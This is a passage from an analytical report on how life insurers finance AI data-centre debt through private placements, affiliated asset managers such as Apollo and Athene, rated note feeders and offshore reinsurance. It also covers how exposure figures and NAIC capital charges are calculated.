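| Loan from the insurer's owner | The parent's lending business | The parent, for arranging the loan and for managing the insurer's money | The vehicle's notes, sometimes labelled "affiliated" |
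| Rated note feeder | A credit fund's manager | The manager, the rating agency and lawyers | The feeder's notes |
| Offshore reinsurance | Any of the above | Any of the above, and the reinsurer's manager | Often only the reinsurer's obligation |

### Public bonds and private placements

When Meta sells ordinary bonds, it hires investment banks to collect orders, set the yield and resell the bonds to investors. The banks keep a margin, usually less than 1% of the amount raised for a company with strong credit. An insurer that buys these bonds lists them under Meta's name, so anyone who takes the time can add up how much it has lent Meta this way.

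In a private placement, the arranger approaches a limited number of investors, who can inspect the contracts and negotiate terms. CoreWeave raised its $8.5 billion DDTL 4.0 loan this way. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on the loan, MUFG and Morgan Stanley designed it and led the search for lenders. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan helped to arrange it. Blackstone Credit & Insurance was the anchor, the lender whose large commitment encourages others to join. Investors offered more money than CoreWeave wanted.

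Blackstone invests insurers' money for a fee, and banks collect their fees from the borrower. An insurer in this deal would list a loan to CoreWeave's subsidiary without mentioning Meta.

CoreWeave wants to raise much more debt this way. Its co-founder Brannin McBee, who called insurers' money unlimited, also said that the company had sold nearly all its computing capacity for 2027, according to 金融界's October report. It will therefore need to pay for a lot of chips soon. *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that US life insurers' general accounts hold nearly $4 trillion of bonds. CoreWeave's $52 billion of debt and leases is about 1.3% of that, so McBee's remark about insurers' money is understandable from the company's position.

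The industry as a whole has limited money to lend. Apollo's Marc Rowan expects AI infrastructure to need $8 trillion, which is twice insurers' entire bond holdings, and insurers have already lent most of that bond money to other borrowers. *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Americans bought a record $461 billion of retail annuities in 2025. Even if insurers put every dollar of such sales into AI, they would need more than 17 years to supply $8 trillion, though they could also reinvest money from maturing bonds.

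### When the lender owns the insurer

Asset managers have gained access to insurers' money by buying life insurers and by signing contracts to manage their investments (S&P Global, 2026). Apollo worked with Athene from its founding in 2009 and merged with it in 2022. KKR owns Global Atlantic, and Brookfield owns American National. By the end of 2025, insurers backed by asset managers accounted for more than 40% of fixed indexed annuity sales among the top 20 sellers. These annuities protect the saver's money and link the return to a market index.

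Athene pools savers' premiums, and Apollo invests them. Apollo's lending businesses find borrowers, negotiate loans and offer the loans to Athene and to outside investors. These businesses originated $309 billion of assets in 2025, about five times as much as in 2020, according to Athene's *“Affiliated” & “Related Party” Assets* (2026), a presentation to investors. Apollo oversees almost all of Athene's $387 billion of investments and originated $283 billion of them, or 73%.

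AI debt certainly passes through Apollo. In January 2026 it announced $3.5 billion of financing for Nvidia chips that xAI would use, in *GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI’s Second Data Center* (2026). Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary of the terms, gives enough detail to follow most of the money:

1. A new special-purpose vehicle raised $3.5 billion by issuing notes and $1.9 billion from shareholders, led by the investment firm Valor.
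2. It spent the $5.4 billion on chips and leased them to xAI for five years.
3. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, guaranteed the lease.
4. The vehicle uses the rent to pay noteholders 7.375% a year, or about $258 million on the full amount, until the notes mature in February 2031.

The notes have an investment-grade private letter rating, which the rating agency gives to the issuer and investors but doesn't publish. The notes' interest rate is about three percentage points below the 10.5% reported for the earlier xAI chip loan. SpaceX's guarantee probably explains much of the difference.

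Apollo describes the lenders as "Apollo-managed funds and affiliates". Athene is an affiliate, so it may well own some of the notes, but that description doesn't establish that it does. According to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026), Apollo used almost the same words in June for a much larger deal, an initial $35 billion for Broadcom's AI chip programme. A table of large financings in Benitez (2026) links that deal to Anthropic and names Blackstone and Morgan Stanley as leading it alongside Apollo.

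Rowan said in November that Apollo and Athene were among the largest investors in the AI boom, according to 金融界's *阿波罗全球管理CEO称保险资金将支撑规模高达8万亿美元的AI建设热潮* (2026). His statement is good evidence that Athene holds AI debt, though it doesn't show which deals Athene bought.

The best-documented purchase involves a chip factory. In 2024 Intel agreed to sell Apollo-managed funds 49% of a joint venture connected to Fab 34, its plant in Ireland, for $11 billion. Apollo set up a vehicle called AP Grange, which issued 6.5% notes maturing in 2045. Athene bought some and still held $4.8 billion of them at the end of 2025, a holding that paid about $312 million a year in interest. Another 44 investors had taken 49% of the issue.

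The money that savers paid for annuities therefore went from Athene to AP Grange and then to Intel. Athene's accounts showed notes from AP Grange, rated BBB+. In the second quarter of 2026 Intel bought back the stake, after the US government, Nvidia and SoftBank invested in the company. Athene recorded a gain of $673 million, about 14% of its holding. About $215 million of that gain belonged to outside investors in Athene's reinsurance companies.

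Fab 34 makes processors and isn't a data centre, so this deal is only similar to the AI deals. None of the affiliated private-credit deals that Athene names in its presentation finances a data centre either. But the list dates from the end of 2025, and Apollo's AI lending has grown quickly since then. In January, Apollo said it had invested just over $40 billion since 2022 in "next-generation infrastructure", a category that also includes renewable energy, and the Broadcom deal alone was nearly that large.

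### Whether Apollo is a good buyer for Athene

Dayen's "dumping grounds" charge is based on a real incentive. Apollo earns more when it arranges more loans, which need buyers, and it also chooses Athene's investments. If it arranged a bad loan to an AI company, it could collect its fees immediately and place the loan with Athene, where the loss might not appear for years.

Athene has responded partly by comparing its related-party investments with those of its rivals. Using filings for the end of 2024, it put its own at 12% of assets, against 22% at Global Atlantic, 30% at American National, 35% at Blackstone's Everlake and 43% at Security Benefit, according to Insurance Business' *Apollo's Athene targets rivals in insurer asset debate*. An investment is broadly "related-party" if the insurer and the issuer have common ownership or management.

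This comparison makes Athene look better because its newer presentation uses general US accounting rules for its own figure, now 13%, but insurance regulators' broader definition of "affiliate" for the nine competitors. Under the regulators' definition, 18% of the assets in Athene's US companies are affiliated, and five of the nine competitors have a smaller share.

Apollo also argues that the label has little meaning. Its video *Don't Judge an Asset by Its Label* presents "affiliated" as a description of who originated an asset. But Apollo originated 73% of Athene's portfolio, and Athene estimates that only 17% is affiliated. An asset usually gets the label because Apollo manages the vehicle that issues the debt. In a deal with the brewer AB InBev, Athene had to label its $1.5 billion of notes as affiliated, while 18 outside institutions that bought $1.4 billion of the same notes did not.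 Athene is right that the label is a poor guide to quality, but it is also a poor guide to the conflict of interest, since Apollo originated another $217 billion of Athene's assets that don't carry it.

Apollo makes a better argument when it says it has "skin in the game". Apollo and Athene have the same shareholders, so if Apollo places a bad loan with Athene, its own shareholders lose money. A manager that works only for a fee would risk only losing a client. The argument is serious, but it is weaker when outside investors supply part of the insurer's capital, or when the people who arrange loans receive their bonuses long before the loans come due.

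Privately negotiated loans also pay insurers more than public bonds do. In April 2026, according to Athene, investment-grade loans that Apollo negotiated directly with companies paid two to three percentage points more than US Treasury bonds, while public BBB bonds paid 1.05 points more. In its *Asset Portfolio Compendium* (2026), Athene says it aims to earn an extra 0.3 to 0.4 points overall through Apollo "without incremental credit risk". On $387 billion, that would be roughly $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion a year. Moody's accepts part of this argument. Its analysts found that owned insurers earn higher returns because they have easier access to their parents' loans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Private Credit to Drive More Life Insurance Growth* (2025). Savers may get some of the benefit through better annuity rates.

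It is much harder to prove that the extra yield comes without extra credit risk. Some of the yield compensates Athene for holding loans that are hard to sell, and some may be for risks that the ratings missed. Only losses over a long period could show how much is for each. From 2021 to 2025 Athene wrote off an average of 0.11% of its fixed-income investments a year, compared with 0.12% at a group of other insurers. That is evidence against the claim that Apollo has been filling Athene with bad loans. But there was no deep recession in those five years, and most AI loans are too new to have had much effect on the figures.

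Athene also points to outside investors who buy the same debt, and to reviews by its own investment committee and independent directors. Outside buyers are a useful check when they put in a lot of money, as they did with Intel. But across the 15 affiliated private-credit deals that Athene lists, they took only 26% on average, and nothing in three of them. The share that outsiders buy would be one of the more useful facts to know about a new AI deal.

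### How a fund becomes a bond

An insurer can also lend through a credit fund, which pools investors' money and makes many loans. Insurers usually have to hold more capital against a direct stake in a fund than against a bond. An insurer can reduce this requirement by investing through a rated note feeder, which invests in the fund and issues notes with credit ratings. The insurer buys the notes and records them as bonds.

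In October 2026 the Swiss firm Partners Group closed a $510 million feeder for one of its funds. US insurers bought the feeder's investment-grade and junior notes, and some also bought equity, according to *Partners Group Closed a $510 Million Rated Feeder* (2026). The fund mostly lends to companies in industries that don't depend heavily on the economic cycle, so the feeder illustrates the structure, not AI debt. The manager charges fees, and the noteholders get what remains after the fund's costs.

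Athene describes the slices of a similar product, in which it has invested $5.4 billion. Apollo's credit funds provide most of the collateral. For every $100 million, about $75 million comes from A-rated notes, $10 million from BBB notes, $5 million from BB notes and $10 million from equity. If the investments lose $12 million, the equity holders lose all $10 million and the BB holders lose the other $2 million. The A-rated notes lose nothing until losses exceed $25 million.

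An insurer that owns only the A-rated notes gets that protection. But an insurer that bought every slice would lose the same $12 million as if it had invested in the funds directly. The only difference is that it would hold most of its investment as bonds. The insurers that bought both notes and equity from Partners Group are partly protected.

Moody's found in October that these feeders were life insurers' fastest-growing way into private credit, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny*. It warned that they save capital but carry untested credit risk, and the NAIC is examining them. *How Rated Note Feeders Help Insurers Tap Private Credit*, written by lawyers for Law360, is more favourable, arguing that the feeders let insurers balance the risks of private credit with the benefits of rated debt. Both views could be right about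 a well-built feeder, but the lawyers' confidence is premature because the structure has rarely been tested by heavy losses.

Moody's warning applies to feeders generally. If a fund lent to CoreWeave, the insurer's list of bonds would show the feeder's notes rather than the CoreWeave loan, so nobody could measure the AI exposure from that list.

### Moving policies to Bermuda

Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. A life insurer pays a reinsurer to take responsibility for some of its policies, and often hands over the investments that back them. The customer still has a contract with the original insurer. A sidecar is a reinsurer, usually based in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, that outside investors fund to take on such policies.

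Suppose an insurer passes $1 billion of annuity promises and $1 billion of assets to a sidecar, and outside investors add $80 million of capital. If the sidecar earns 6% on the $1.08 billion, it makes $64.8 million a year. It owes $45 million if the annuities credit 4.5%, and an asset manager might charge 0.4%, or $4.3 million. That leaves about $15.5 million, a 19% return for the investors before other costs. These figures are invented, but they show why investors want the business and why the manager has reason to look for higher yields. The manager may earn another fee if it also arranged the loans that the sidecar buys.

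Offshore reinsurance can remove AI debt from an insurer's US filing, depending on the contract. If the insurer hands over the assets, its list of bonds gets shorter, and it reports that the reinsurer is responsible for the policies. In other contracts, the insurer keeps the assets on its books and passes their gains and losses to the reinsurer, so the bonds stay in the filing.

Life and annuity sidecars in Bermuda have taken on an estimated $375 billion of obligations, four times as much as in 2021, according to a Morningstar DBRS report that Rosanes (2026) describes in *Private credit backs your clients' annuities, but disclosure is thin*. The report also gives a growth rate of about 32% a year over four years, which would only triple the total. At that rate, a fourfold increase would take about five years. MetLife and the investment firm General Atlantic launched Chariot Re in 2025, and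 Fortitude Re and Carlyle set up FCA Re in 2026.

Most sidecars don't publish what they invest in. The German insurer Allianz started a sidecar called Sconset Re in 2025 with Pimco, an asset manager it owns. Pimco was one of the lead firms on both the Hyperion bonds and the bonds for Oracle's Michigan campus, according to Benitez. There is no evidence that Sconset Re bought either, but if it keeps its investments private, as most sidecars do, outsiders can't check whether it did.

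Athene is more open than most insurers. It publishes a breakdown of its entire $387 billion, which includes $95 billion that belongs to outside investors in its own sidecars. Those investors shared in the Intel gain.

Because the NAIC recognises Bermuda's regulation, a US insurer that reinsures there can usually get credit for the reinsurance while requiring less collateral from the reinsurer. Sidecars also bring in new capital. But state regulators worry that these arrangements leave them with less information. Berry (2026), in *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?*, reports concern about state regulators' oversight of opaque investments and about whether insurers have set aside enough for claims. In March the NAIC's president, Scott White, said regulators need to know when insurers move into complex, hard-to-sell investments or into offshore jurisdictions with different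 rules.

### How much private credit insurers hold

All the industry totals cover private credit of every kind, so a loan secured on an airline's frequent-flyer programme counts the same as one secured on Nvidia chips. The totals show how much debt reaches insurers by these routes, but not how much of it paid for AI.

Privately placed bonds made up 48.4% of life insurers' bonds at the end of 2025, up from 37.4% five years earlier, according to S&P figures reported by Rosanes. Moody's used a narrower measure and found $807 billion of highly illiquid debt, or 20% of a $4 trillion portfolio (Bloomberg Law, *US Life Insurers Held $807 Billion of Highly Illiquid Credit*, 2026). *Growing private credit exposure raises liquidity and concentration risks* (Mixides, 2026) gives the amount a year earlier as $685 billion, so it grew by 18%. Athene and Global Atlantic each increased their private credit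 by about 30% over the period Moody's studied, faster than the market, according to Private Equity Wire.

| Measure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---:|---|
| Privately placed bonds (S&P) | about $1.9 trillion | Bonds that insurers report as private placements |
| Private credit (Law360) | almost $1 trillion | Insurers' estimated share of a $3 trillion market |
| Highly illiquid debt (Moody's) | $807 billion | Debt with a private letter rating, no formal outside rating, or no observable market price |
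| Privately rated debt (Law360) | $419 billion | Debt with unpublished ratings |

These amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. They differ so much because researchers have to decide what counts as private credit. Insurers' annual statements have no separate category for it, as ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points out.

The share of Athene's investments that counts as private credit depends heavily on the definition. It is 0.4% if the term means only risky loans to indebted companies, 20% if it means corporate and asset-backed debt that investors buy privately, and 63% if it also includes mortgages and bonds that only large institutions can buy. Athene prefers to emphasise the smallest figure, but that figure is almost useless for assessing AI debt because it would exclude an investment-grade loan for a data centre. The 20% figure, about $75 billion, is a much better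 guide to the part of Athene's portfolio where such loans would appear.

### Insurers that cover a bank's losses

Barclays analysts counted the AI debt that insurers own, and the bank has also looked for insurers to share the risk of its own AI loans. It wants protection on more than $10 billion of debt, according to Duarte and Shaw (2026) in *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt*. On some loans, it hoped to pass on more than half the credit risk. The talks were exploratory in late October, and Barclays declined to comment.

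An insurer can take on part of a loan's risk without lending any money, by covering some of the bank's losses. Suppose Barclays lends $500 million to a data-centre developer and pays an insurer a premium to cover half of any loss. If the developer defaults and Barclays recovers $300 million, the bank has lost $200 million and the insurer pays $100 million of it. Because Barclays has passed on some of the risk, it also needs less regulatory capital for the loan and can use the freed capital to lend again.

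The sellers are credit risk insurers, and Duarte and Shaw identify no life insurer among them. General insurers and specialists, many of them in the Lloyd's of London market, usually write this cover. US life insurers are licensed to sell life, annuity and health policies, and don't normally offer credit risk insurance. Some insurance groups own both kinds of company, but each company has its own capital and its own obligations to customers. A loss on Barclays' loans would fall on the company that sold the cover, not on the general account that backs a life insurer's annuities.

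The sellers may not have room for much more. In a survey that the broker Willis Towers Watson published in May, several said they were near or already at their limits for data centres.

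## Which insurers hold the debt, and how much

US life insurers don't have to report how much they have lent for AI infrastructure, so anyone estimating it has to choose which investments to add up and what to compare the total with. Depending on those choices, the result for the same portfolio can be less than 1% or more than 100%.

### What to count, and what to divide it by

An insurer's exposure to AI debt is the value, in its accounts, of the debt it owns directly or through a fund. Forecasting the insurer's losses would also require estimates of how many borrowers will default and how much lenders will recover.

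The hypothetical insurer from the earlier example has $1,000 million of assets and $70 million of surplus. Here, $75 million of those assets is debt that someone might count as AI-related. Each row of the table adds one more kind of debt to the running total.

| Kind of debt added | Amount, $ million | Running total, $ million | Total as a share of assets | Total as a share of surplus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
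| Chip-backed loans | 5 | 5 | 0.5% | 7% |
| Bonds backed by a hyperscaler's lease | 20 | 25 | 2.5% | 36% |
| Data-centre securitisations | 10 | 35 | 3.5% | 50% |
| Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | 25 | 60 | 6.0% | 86% |
| Power and fibre | 15 | 75 | 7.5% | 107% |

If AI debt means money borrowed for data centres, their equipment and chips, this insurer holds about $60 million of it. That is a generous count, because it includes ordinary Meta bonds, and Meta can spend that money on other things. Debt for power and fibre is harder to justify including. A fibre network also carries films and phone calls, and its owner would still have customers if AI companies stopped paying.

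Leaving out the hyperscalers' bonds helps isolate the riskier debt, but it understates how heavily the insurer depends on a few technology companies. In March, three officials at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet borrowing was increasing insurers' exposure to those companies, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). The invented insurer owns $25 million of hyperscalers' bonds, and another $20 million of its investments depends on rent the hyperscalers pay, so counting only the bonds would miss almost half of the $45 million total.

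Central banks' estimates of AI's share of the bond market differ because they count different things. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Federal Reserve put the share for 2026 at about 31%, but it counted every kind of company that borrowed for advanced computing and compared the total with bonds from non-financial companies only. The Bank of England's figure covers only hyperscalers and implies a market of about $3.8 trillion a year, so the comparison is probably with bonds sold worldwide. The AI share of an American insurer's bond purchases probably falls between the two percentages, since the insurer buys mostly in the US market but also buys bonds from banks.

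The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference. The $60 million is 6% of the invented insurer's assets but 86% of its surplus. Both a manager who calls the holding small and a critic who says the insurer has bet nearly all its own capital on AI would be telling the truth. Surplus is the better base for judging danger, but almost any large holding looks alarming when measured against it. The same insurer's mortgages equal 143% of surplus, and its public bonds 857%. A percentage of surplus is useful mainly for comparing one insurer with another, or AI debt with an insurer's other large holdings.

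### Barclays' count

Barclays' analysis of October 2026 is the best-known attempt to measure life insurers' holdings. The figures below come from a reposted summary of that research, which could easily omit the definitions behind its percentages. They are still useful, but may not be accurate to the nearest percentage point.

- US life insurers hold about 15% of public data-centre credit.
- They hold up to 85% of some individual deals.
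- Athene's digital infrastructure investments equal 105% of its statutory surplus.

Analysts can build a count like this by taking a list of data-centre deals, looking for each one in insurers' regulatory filings and adding up the amounts. Every US insurer gives regulators a full list of its bonds once a year and reports its purchases and sales each quarter. The method works best for public bonds, which have standard identifying numbers and well-documented terms. It works less well for private loans to little-known vehicles.

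The 15% figure is insurers' share of the market, so their exposure depends on the market's size. If "public data-centre credit" included all the outstanding public debt for advanced computing in the Fed's figure of $1.1 trillion, insurers would hold about $165 billion, or 4% of their nearly $4 trillion of bonds. If it included only bonds backed by particular data centres, the market would be much smaller. At a hypothetical size of $200 billion, insurers would hold $30 billion, less than 1% of their bonds.

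Either result would be modest for the industry as a whole, but neither includes private loans such as CoreWeave's DDTL 4.0, so total exposure must be higher. An industry total also doesn't show how the debt is distributed among insurers. If five companies owned most of the $30 billion and hundreds of others owned almost none, the industry average would greatly understate the exposure of those five.

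An 85% share of a securitisation may be less money than a 15% share of a much larger bond. Insurers that bought 85% of a $400 million securitisation would hold $340 million, while insurers that bought 15% of the $27.3 billion Hyperion bond would hold about $4.1 billion.

When insurers own most of a bond and want to sell it, the investors who know it best are other insurers, which may be trying to sell for the same reason. It also means that few outside investors have bought the bond at that price with their own money. Apollo and Athene point to outside buyers as evidence that their loans are sound. That evidence would be weak for a deal that was 85% held by insurers, especially if the same manager had chosen it for several of them.

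### What 105% of surplus means at Athene

Athene has the most striking figure. If it is right, the company's digital infrastructure investments equal 105% of its surplus. That doesn't mean Athene is close to insolvency, since those investments would have to lose about 95% of their value to use up the surplus.

Comparing the figure with Athene's total investments requires knowing the size of its surplus. The invented insurer's surplus was 7% of its assets. If Athene's surplus were between 5% and 10% of its $387 billion of investments, a holding of 105% of surplus would be worth $20 billion to $41 billion, or roughly 5% to 11% of those investments.

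Apollo's own lending gives a rough check on that range. Milliman, an actuarial consulting firm, says Apollo invested about $38 billion in next-generation infrastructure, digital platforms and computing capacity from 2022 to 2025. If Athene had bought all of it, and none had been repaid, the holding would have been about 10% of Athene's investments. Apollo also places loans with outside investors, so Athene's share must have been smaller. But Athene can also buy digital infrastructure debt that Apollo did not arrange, and the $35 billion Broadcom deal in June 2026 was almost as large as Apollo's investment over the previous four years. Athene's holding therefore seems more likely to have been in the lower half of the range at the end of 2025, but it could have moved well up the range since.

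"Digital infrastructure" is also an imprecise measure of AI debt. The term usually covers fibre networks, mobile-phone masts and data centres that store ordinary business records, and usually leaves out the general bonds of Meta or Microsoft. The 105% therefore probably includes some debt that has little to do with AI and omits some that does. There is no good way to tell which error is larger without the list of holdings.

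The investments and the surplus may also belong to different companies. Athene has insurers in the US and reinsurers in Bermuda. If an American insurer reinsures policies but keeps the bonds, dividing the bonds by its surplus alone overstates the strain, because the reinsurer's capital can also absorb losses on them. If it transfers the bonds to the reinsurer, the ratio is too low. Outside investors in Athene's sidecars would also bear part of any loss.

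Neither Apollo nor Athene seems to have responded publicly to the 105% figure. The closest to a response is Marc Rowan's remark in November, which 金融界 reported, that Apollo was financing investment-grade companies. This would be a good defence of the loans' quality if Meta or Broadcom had to repay most of the debt in the portfolio. The remark is consistent with a large holding, and Rowan's boast that Apollo and Athene are among the biggest investors in the AI boom makes one more believable.

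Athene generally divides its own figures by assets, as with the 13% for related-party investments. On that base, its digital infrastructure would be the 5% to 11% above, which sounds far less worrying than 105%. Assets are a reasonable base for describing how diversified Athene is, but Barclays' denominator is better for judging how well it could withstand a bad outcome in this one industry.

### Other companies with links to AI lenders

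The evidence is much weaker for individual insurers other than Athene, and mostly consists of their connections to firms that lend to AI projects. Milliman notes that Brookfield bought American Equity Investment Life in 2024, two years after American National, and that AIG and Resolution Life formed partnerships with Blackstone in 2021. It suggests that such managers may use insurers' long-term money for AI, power, energy and utilities. But the fact that an insurer's owner lends to data centres doesn't prove that the insurer has bought the loans.

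| Insurer | Link to an AI lender | What is known about its AI debt |
|---|---|---|
| Athene | Apollo merged with it | Reported digital infrastructure equal to 105% of surplus, and Rowan's statement that it is a large AI investor |
| Global Atlantic | KKR owns it | Fast growth in private credit generally |
| American National and American Equity | Brookfield owns them | The ownership link only |
| AIG and Resolution Life | Partnerships with Blackstone | Blackstone anchored CoreWeave's DDTL 4.0, but the clients whose money it used are not public |
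| Allianz | It owns Pimco | Pimco helped to lead the Hyperion and Michigan bond sales, but that doesn't show that Allianz bought them |

An insurer with no connection to a private-credit firm could own more AI debt than any company below Athene in the table if it bought enough hyperscaler bonds, so the table is not a ranking.

That possibility makes it hard to compare insurers owned by asset managers with older companies. Some older companies, such as MetLife and Prudential Financial, are publicly traded. Others, such as New York Life and Northwestern Mutual, are mutuals, which belong to their policyholders. Insurers in both groups need large quantities of investment-grade bonds, and hyperscalers have become some of the largest sellers, so the differences between the groups may be small if the count includes ordinary corporate bonds.

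The differences are probably larger for chip loans and other privately arranged debt, because an insurer whose parent arranges such loans has easier access to them. Older insurers also lend privately, many through departments they have had for decades. *Insurance stress tests show resilience amid private credit concerns*, a commentary by the asset manager Vontobel, argues that taking the extra yield on hard-to-sell loans is "not only possible, but advisable" for life insurers. The argument applies just as well to a mutual with twenty-year obligations as to Athene, and perhaps better, since many of Athene's annuity customers can leave much sooner.

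Mutuals and insurers owned by asset managers may differ more in their surplus than in their holdings of AI debt. A mutual can't sell shares if it runs short of capital, so it has good reason to build up a large surplus from past profits. Suppose, using invented figures, that a mutual and an insurer owned by an asset manager each have 6% of their assets in AI debt, and that surplus is 12% of assets at the mutual and 7% at the other insurer. The debt then equals 50% of the mutual's surplus and 86% of the other insurer's, so the mutual could absorb a much larger loss on it relative to its size. Some insurers owned by asset managers will have more capital than some mutuals.

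I expect a proper comparison would show that life insurers owned by asset managers hold similar amounts of hyperscalers' bonds to other life insurers, but more complex debt.

 

### European and British insurers

European insurers can own AI debt without buying dollar assets because hyperscalers now sell bonds in euros, which suit insurers that owe their customers euros. In November, the European Central Bank (ECB) identified such bonds as a source of direct exposure for euro-area investors, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

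The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns in its foreword that "rising exposures to AI and sovereign debt warrant attention", and finds the weaknesses more pronounced in some parts of the non-bank financial sector, which includes insurers, pension funds and investment funds. The foreword gives no figure for insurers' AI debt. The heading of the review's section on insurers and pension funds is fairly reassuring, saying that they "weather rising yields and market volatility".

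Two days before the review came out, the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said that euro area investment funds had significantly increased their holdings of AI companies' shares and debt, according to The Brussels Times' *The rush towards AI could prove costly for investors, ECB warns* (2026). Insurers also invest in funds, so some of this exposure may belong to them or their customers, but his remarks are mainly evidence about funds.

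In May, the ECB had estimated how a severe shock to private credit would affect different institutions. In its scenario, direct losses were limited, but the wider fall in markets did more damage, particularly to insurers and pension funds, according to Asia Business Daily's *ECB*. Insurers lost the most in absolute terms. They owned more private credit than the others, had weaker claims on repayment, and also lost money on shares (Insurance Journal, 2026). Pension funds lost the most relative to their total assets, while banks lost at most 1.3% of their equity.

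This exercise covered all private credit, so we can't use it to work out what AI debt alone would cost a European insurer. It still shows why the base matters, because insurers lose the most in euros but pension funds lose the most as a share of assets. The figure for banks uses a third base and can't be compared with either.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thinks that growing links between lenders make trouble in one market more likely to spread to others, although it found that the UK financial system had been resilient. It puts hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion, but this figure does not show how much British insurers have lent them. The Bank expects AI companies to need still more money in 2027, including from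 private credit. Morningstar reports that the Bank is also concerned that off-balance-sheet arrangements make it harder to judge whether companies could meet their future obligations. British insurers that lend to those companies face the same difficulty.

British life insurers generally don't have to disclose where their private credit borrowers are, which industries those borrowers work in, or whether the insurer holds a loan directly or through a structured product, according to Private Equity Wire. Without this data, the rating agency S&P tried to estimate the insurers' private credit holdings using "Level 3" assets as a stand-in. Level 3 assets are investments that a company values mainly with its own models and assumptions because market prices are not available.

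S&P excluded infrastructure debt and some types of mortgage from that measure. This may be sensible for a study of private credit, but it seriously limits the measure's use for finding AI debt, because an insurer could easily classify a data-centre loan as infrastructure. A British insurer that did so could double its lending to data centres without changing S&P's estimate.

### What the filings leave out

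American filings are more detailed than British ones because they list individual bonds. But an analyst who doesn't know what Beignet Investor LLC and VCI Asset Holdings 2 own could read an insurer's list without recognising either as an issuer of data-centre debt.

Analysts can identify the big deals from press reports, but small private loans and debt held through rated note feeders or offshore reinsurers are harder to find. Berry says insurers have also moved obligations to captives, which are reinsurers they own.

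Company presentations can fill some of these gaps, but each insurer chooses its own categories. Vontobel warns that this makes insurers' private-credit disclosures hard to compare, and the same problem affects figures for "digital infrastructure". One insurer may include a fibre network and another may not, so a ranking based on their presentations could be wrong.

The annual list also goes out of date quickly. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in the first ten months of 2026, none of which was in insurers' year-end 2025 lists. Quarterly reports of purchases help, but analysts must add them up deal by deal. The reports can also miss AI debt bought by a fund that an insurer already owns, because the insurer may not have a new purchase to report.

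For a delayed draw loan such as CoreWeave's DDTL 4.0, an insurer's list of bonds and loans shows only what the borrower has drawn so far, not the full amount the insurer has committed. If an insurer has committed $200 million and CoreWeave has drawn $120 million of it, the insurer's exposure can rise by another $80 million without a new decision to invest.

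## What an investment-grade rating means for an insurer

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay in full and on time, compared with other borrowers. The grades run from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC, and most agencies add a plus or minus to mark finer steps, called notches. Ratings of BBB- and above are investment grade. An agency that rates data-centre notes BBB considers them about as safe as other BBB debt. It is not predicting that the notes will pay, or judging whether an insurer could sell them or whether their yield is fair.

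Most investors can treat a rating as one opinion among several, but for a US life insurer it also helps determine risk-based capital, the minimum capital that regulators require.

### From a letter grade to a capital charge

Once an agency has rated a bond, the NAIC usually converts the rating directly into one of its own 20 grades, called designations. The Securities Valuation Office, the NAIC unit that assesses insurers' investments, does no analysis of its own in these cases. Regulators call this the filing exemption. Any agency registered with the federal securities regulator can apply to take part, and the NAIC has no further criteria. In *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, NAIC staff Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026) say of the rating agencies that regulators "are relying on them with no oversight", though they add that a vetting process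 is coming.

Each designation has a factor, the percentage of the bond's value that counts towards required capital. The factors below come from the NAIC's *RBC Proposal Form* (2026). The last column lists deals with each rating, on the assumption that an insurer would report them as ordinary bonds.

| Agency rating | NAIC designation | Factor | Charge on $1 billion | Example |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
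| AAA | 1.A | 0.158% | $1.6 million | |
| AA- | 1.D | 0.523% | $5.2 million | Meta's own bonds |
| A+ | 1.E | 0.657% | $6.6 million | Hyperion bonds |
| A- | 1.G | 1.016% | $10.2 million | CoreWeave's DDTL 4.0 |
| BBB | 2.B | 1.523% | $15.2 million | Oracle's Michigan campus |
| BBB- | 2.C | 2.168% | $21.7 million | |
| BB+ | 3.A | 3.151% | $31.5 million | |
| BB | 3.B | 4.537% | $45.4 million | CoreWeave's DDTL 5.0 |
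| B | 4.B | 9.535% | $95.4 million | |
| CCC | 5.B | 23.798% | $238.0 million | |

The factors come from a simulation that ran a portfolio of 400 bonds through ten years of changing economic conditions, 2,000 times. Each year, every bond's chance of default depended on its grade and on the economy, with default rates taken from history. The simulation's designers set the factors so that the capital would have been enough in at least 92% of runs for each grade, and 96% for the whole portfolio.

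The charge therefore makes sense only for a bond that is one of many. If an insurer owned $1 billion of BBB data-centre notes and lost 40% of it, the loss would be $400 million, and the $15.2 million charge would cover less than 4% of that. The charges on the other bonds are supposed to cover the rest, which works as long as those bonds don't default for the same reason. The formula also uses the default history of bonds in general. AI data centres have hardly any default history, so BBB notes on a new campus carry the same charge as a brewer's BBB bonds.

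The NAIC also adjusts an insurer's total bond charge for the number of issuers it lends to. An insurer that lends to only 50 issuers multiplies its bond charges by 2.4, while one that lends to 1,000 multiplies them by about 0.95. Insurers may count issuers by the first six digits of each bond's identifying number. Those digits would normally differ for Meta, the Hyperion vehicle and CoreWeave's subsidiary, so an insurer that lends to all three would get credit for spreading its risk even if it depends on Meta's payments for all of them.

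### The same notes at BBB and BB

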